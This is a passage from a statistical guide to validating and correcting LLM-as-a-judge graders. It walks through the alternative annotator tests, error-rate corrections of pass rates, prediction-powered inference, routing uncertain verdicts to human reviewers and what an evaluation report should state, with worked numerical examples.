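To decide how much agreement is enough, DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a grader if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished from the experts' agreement with each other. The weakness of this rule is that a small sample makes it easier to pass. Suppose experts agree with each other 85% of the time and with the grader 70% of the time. The margin of error on this 15-point difference is about 16 points with 50 responses, so the grader passes, but only about 8 points with 200 responses, so the same grader fails.

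Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the burden of proof on the grader instead. Their test needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 responses:

1. Leave out one rater. For each response, measure how closely the grader matches the remaining raters, and how closely the omitted rater does.
2. Calculate the share of responses on which the grader is at least as close as the omitted rater, and the share on which the omitted rater is at least as close as the grader. Ties count towards both.
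3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The allowance, ε, accounts for a grader costing less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, so it is largest when the grader would replace an expert.

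Suppose the grader is closer on 20 of 100 responses, the omitted rater is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the grader's share is 0.75 and the rater's is 0.80. With ε at 0.2, the grader's share must exceed 0.60, and it does so significantly (p = 0.014 before the correction). With ε at 0.1, it must exceed 0.70, and the result is no longer significant (p = 0.23). Because ε can decide the outcome, a developer should choose it before seeing any results.

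Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, even with ε at 0.2. When they split SummEval by criterion, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. Adding four scored examples to the prompt helped. On samples of 100 SummEval ratings, GPT-4o mini went from beating none of the experts to beating 77% of them on average. On MT-Bench, the benchmark on which GPT-4 became known for matching human experts, GPT-4o still failed, with a best average of 40%.

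The test requires each person to rate a good number of responses. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for projects in which many people rate a few responses each. It draws three human ratings per response, replaces one with the grader's and measures how much disagreement among the three ratings changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the responses. With the default settings, the grader passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples.

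On SummEval, the human panel's agreement was 0.60, so its disagreement was 0.40, and a panel with one human replaced by a model could fall to about 0.56 agreement and still pass. Replacing one rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.65, but GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54 and failed. Across 20 collections and 18 models, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 95 when each grader used its best prompt. About 100 responses were often enough for the test.

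Neither test can make up for bad human ratings. Calderon and colleagues warn that a developer could make a grader pass by comparing it with careless raters. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even a grader that answered at random could pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using their test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

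A grader that makes mistakes usually reports the wrong pass rate. If people have labelled some responses as good or bad, a developer can measure two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of good responses that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. The observed pass rate is made up of good responses that the grader passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

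observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to model graders. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, and passes 75% of chatbot A's responses and 80% of chatbot B's.

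| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Corrected pass rate | (0.75 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 70% | (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 80% | 10 points |

The grader wrongly passes 40% of the bad responses, which inflates the score of the chatbot that has more of them. For B, the two kinds of error cancel out. The correction doubles the gap between the chatbots because the formula divides it by 0.50.

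The correction also magnifies the uncertainty. With n graded responses, m₁ labelled good ones and m₀ labelled bad ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − true)² × spec × (1 − spec) / m₀ + true² × sens × (1 − sens) / m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

With 1,000 graded responses and 100 labels of each kind, chatbot A's corrected pass rate is 70%, with a margin of error of 11 points. Labelling 200 random responses from chatbot A and ignoring the grader would give a margin of 6 points, so using a grader this inaccurate makes the estimate of a single pass rate less precise. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the margin would be 5 points, slightly better than labelling alone.

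In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. Most developers will need more labels for the same precision, because the corrected pass rate in that example is 0% and the interval can't extend below it.

The grader is more useful for comparing the two chatbots, because the same 200 labels can be used for both. With 1,000 graded responses from each chatbot, the corrected gap is 10 points, with a margin of about 8. Labelling 100 responses from each and ignoring the grader would give a margin of 12.

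But sharing the labels works only if the grader makes the same errors on both chatbots. Suppose B's bad answers are longer and more polished, and the grader's specificity on them is 0.40 instead of 0.60. B's true pass rate is then (0.80 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.30 = 67%, three points below A's 70%, but the shared correction would put B ten points ahead. The biases described earlier, such as a preference for long answers or for the grader's own model family, are likely to cause this kind of difference in errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also treats equal error rates as an assumption behind reusing one set of labels for several models.

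The obvious solution is to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each chatbot, but this takes many more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a comparison with 48 labelled examples on each side, where the corrected interval for the difference included zero. Very small samples can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

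The correction is more reliable when the grader is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so the correction would change an observed rate of 10% to about 8%. It still assumes that these error rates hold across all 65,704 pairs, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

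With this method, the labelled sample doesn't need the same share of good responses as everyday traffic. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the share of good responses ranged from 30% to 70% in the labelled sample and was about 51% in the data being estimated, yet the average error in the corrected rate stayed below 0.7 percentage points. A developer can therefore include extra bad responses in the labelled sample, as long as they are the kind the chatbot normally gives.

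### Combining many scores with a few human ratings

The pass-rate correction needs a separate estimate of each kind of error. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the average difference between the human ratings and the grader's scores, so it also works for averages on a five-point scale. The grader scores a large number of responses, and people rate a small random sample from the same source:

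estimate = grader's average on the unrated responses + average of (human rating − grader's score) on the rated ones

Suppose the grader's average relevance score is 3.9 on 2,000 responses that no human has rated. On another 100 responses, the human average is 3.5 and the grader's average is 3.8. The grader's average is 0.3 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 responses is 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6.

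The estimate differs from the human average of 3.5 because the grader's scores suggest that the 100 rated responses were slightly worse than usual. How much to trust that adjustment depends on how well the grader's scores track the human ratings. A refined version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on the unrated responses − grader's average on the rated ones)

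With λ = 1 this is the same as the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight for n rated and N unrated responses:

λ = covariance of human ratings and grader's scores / [(1 + n/N) × variance of grader's scores]

In the example, suppose the standard deviation is 1.0 for the human ratings and 0.9 for the grader's scores. The table gives the margin of error of the average for two levels of correlation between the ratings and the scores.

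| Correlation | Human ratings only | λ = 1 | Best λ | Human ratings needed for the same margin as the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.20 | ±0.19 | ±0.17 | 131 |
| 0.8 | ±0.20 | ±0.13 | ±0.12 | 256 |

With a correlation of 0.5, which is about what GPT-4 reached on SummEval, 2,000 grader scores improve the estimate only as much as 31 extra human ratings would. The best λ is then 0.53, and the estimate is 3.5 + 0.53 × 0.1 = 3.55.

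Unlike the pass-rate correction, this method requires the rated responses to be a random sample of the chatbot's output. A developer who has added extra bad responses has to leave them out or weight them. The adjustment also applies to only one chatbot, so comparing two chatbots requires human ratings of both.

### How much labelling a grader can save

More grader scores can't make up for a weak correlation. Dorner and colleagues show that, however many responses the grader scores, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

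1 / (1 − correlation²)

This is 1.33 when the correlation is 0.5 and 2.8 when it is 0.8. They also prove that, for right-or-wrong scores, no other unbiased method can do better with the same random samples.

Their main result is that when a new model is better than the grader, the grader can at best halve the number of labels needed. This is because the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels can't exceed 0.5 if the grader agrees with those labels no more often than the model answers correctly. The limit holds even when agreement is high. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the grader passes 80 of the right answers and fails 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The grader is correct 88% of the time, but more than half of the 18 answers it fails are right. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.54, so 100 labels combined with the grader's verdicts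 are worth at most 141 labels without them.

In practice, the savings were often smaller than the limit. With GPT-4 as the grader on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it also stayed below two unless a leading model graded a much weaker one. Using the grader's probabilities instead of right-or-wrong verdicts raised the factor, but not above two when the graded model was about as good as the grader or better.

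The limit of two applies when grading a response is about as hard as writing it. Grading can be much easier, for example when the grader has a reference answer or the pool's web page with its opening hours. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, Dorner and colleagues' limit rises to four. The comparison also makes less sense for fluency, because it is unclear how to compare a grader's skill at judging fluency with a chatbot's skill at writing fluently. The formula with the correlation still applies, and a developer can use it on the labelled sample to help decide whether the grader is worth running for this purpose.

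Halving the number of labels needed is still useful when experts charge by the hour, but 20 labels and a good grader won't replace 500 labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limit applies when crowd workers' ratings stand in for experts'.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A correction improves an average but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong. When individual verdicts matter, a developer can accept the grader's high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to people. Choosing the confidence threshold is the hard part.

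*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets this threshold with about 500 human labels, for graders that pick the better of two responses. The developer chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people. The method starts at the highest confidence level and lowers the threshold step by step. At each step it calculates an upper bound on how often the grader and people disagree, and it stops before the bound exceeds 15%.

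Suppose that 200 of the 500 labelled pairs have a confidence of at least 0.9, and the grader is wrong on 20 of them. The error rate is 10% and the upper bound is about 13%, so this threshold is acceptable. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 gives 250 pairs with 32 errors. The error rate of 12.8% is within the target, but the upper bound is about 16%, so the threshold stays at 0.9. With Jung and colleagues' settings, a threshold chosen this way meets the target at least 90% of the time.

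The confidence measure matters because models tend to be overconfident. Jung and colleagues ran the grader up to five times, each time with a different set of human-rated examples in the prompt, and averaged the probabilities, instead of asking the grader for its confidence or using the probability of its answer. This method roughly halved GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it agreed with people.

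They also started with a cheap model and passed uncertain pairs to stronger ones. On a set of Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4 alone matched human judgments about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the system judged 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 produced only 17.5% of those verdicts, and cheaper models produced the rest. The other 37% of pairs got no verdict, and these are the ones to send to people.

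Sending uncertain cases to another model is less promising. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a cheap classifier that passed its uncertain cases to language models. This mainly saved money, and even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader, because the models made many of the same mistakes.

People will find many of these cases hard too. In Jung and colleagues' data, an average of 90% of raters sided with the majority when the system gave a verdict, but only about 82% did when it gave none. A single reviewer's opinion is therefore less reliable on the responses sent for review, and important cases need two or three reviewers.

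The method assumes that higher confidence goes with fewer disagreements. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this assumption can fail in practice and proposes training a separate confidence estimator. Azure's evaluators return one whole number and no confidence score, so a developer would have to use a substitute, such as the share of repeated runs in which a response passes, and check on labelled data that the substitute predicts errors.

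Reports must also include the responses the grader is unsure about. Suppose the grader is confident about 700 of 1,000 responses and passes 630 of them, and people pass 150 of the remaining 300. The overall pass rate is 78%, but counting only the confident verdicts would give 90%.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the grading and judge how far to trust it. Calderon and colleagues also recommend describing the human raters' expertise, training and instructions, and publishing their ratings. The table uses made-up results to show what a report on the pool's chatbot might state.

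| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release version 5 if at least 80% of its responses are good enough |
| Grader and version | GPT-6.1 Terra on Azure, automatic upgrades off, 1–3 December 2026 |
| Prompt | Full text attached, including the rubric and all examples |
| Scale and threshold | Relevance from 1 to 5 in whole numbers; 4 or higher passes |
| Settings | Default reasoning effort, no output limit |
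| Responses and runs | 1,000 responses, one run each; 6 missing scores, all recovered on a second try |
| Human baseline | Two trained employees agreed on 180 of 200 other responses from version 5 (90%, kappa 0.80) |
| Grader's errors | Passed 95 of 100 good responses and failed 90 of 100 bad ones |
| Result | 74% observed and 75% corrected, with a 95% interval of 70% to 81% |
| Conclusion | The results don't show that version 5 reaches 80%, so the pool doesn't release it |
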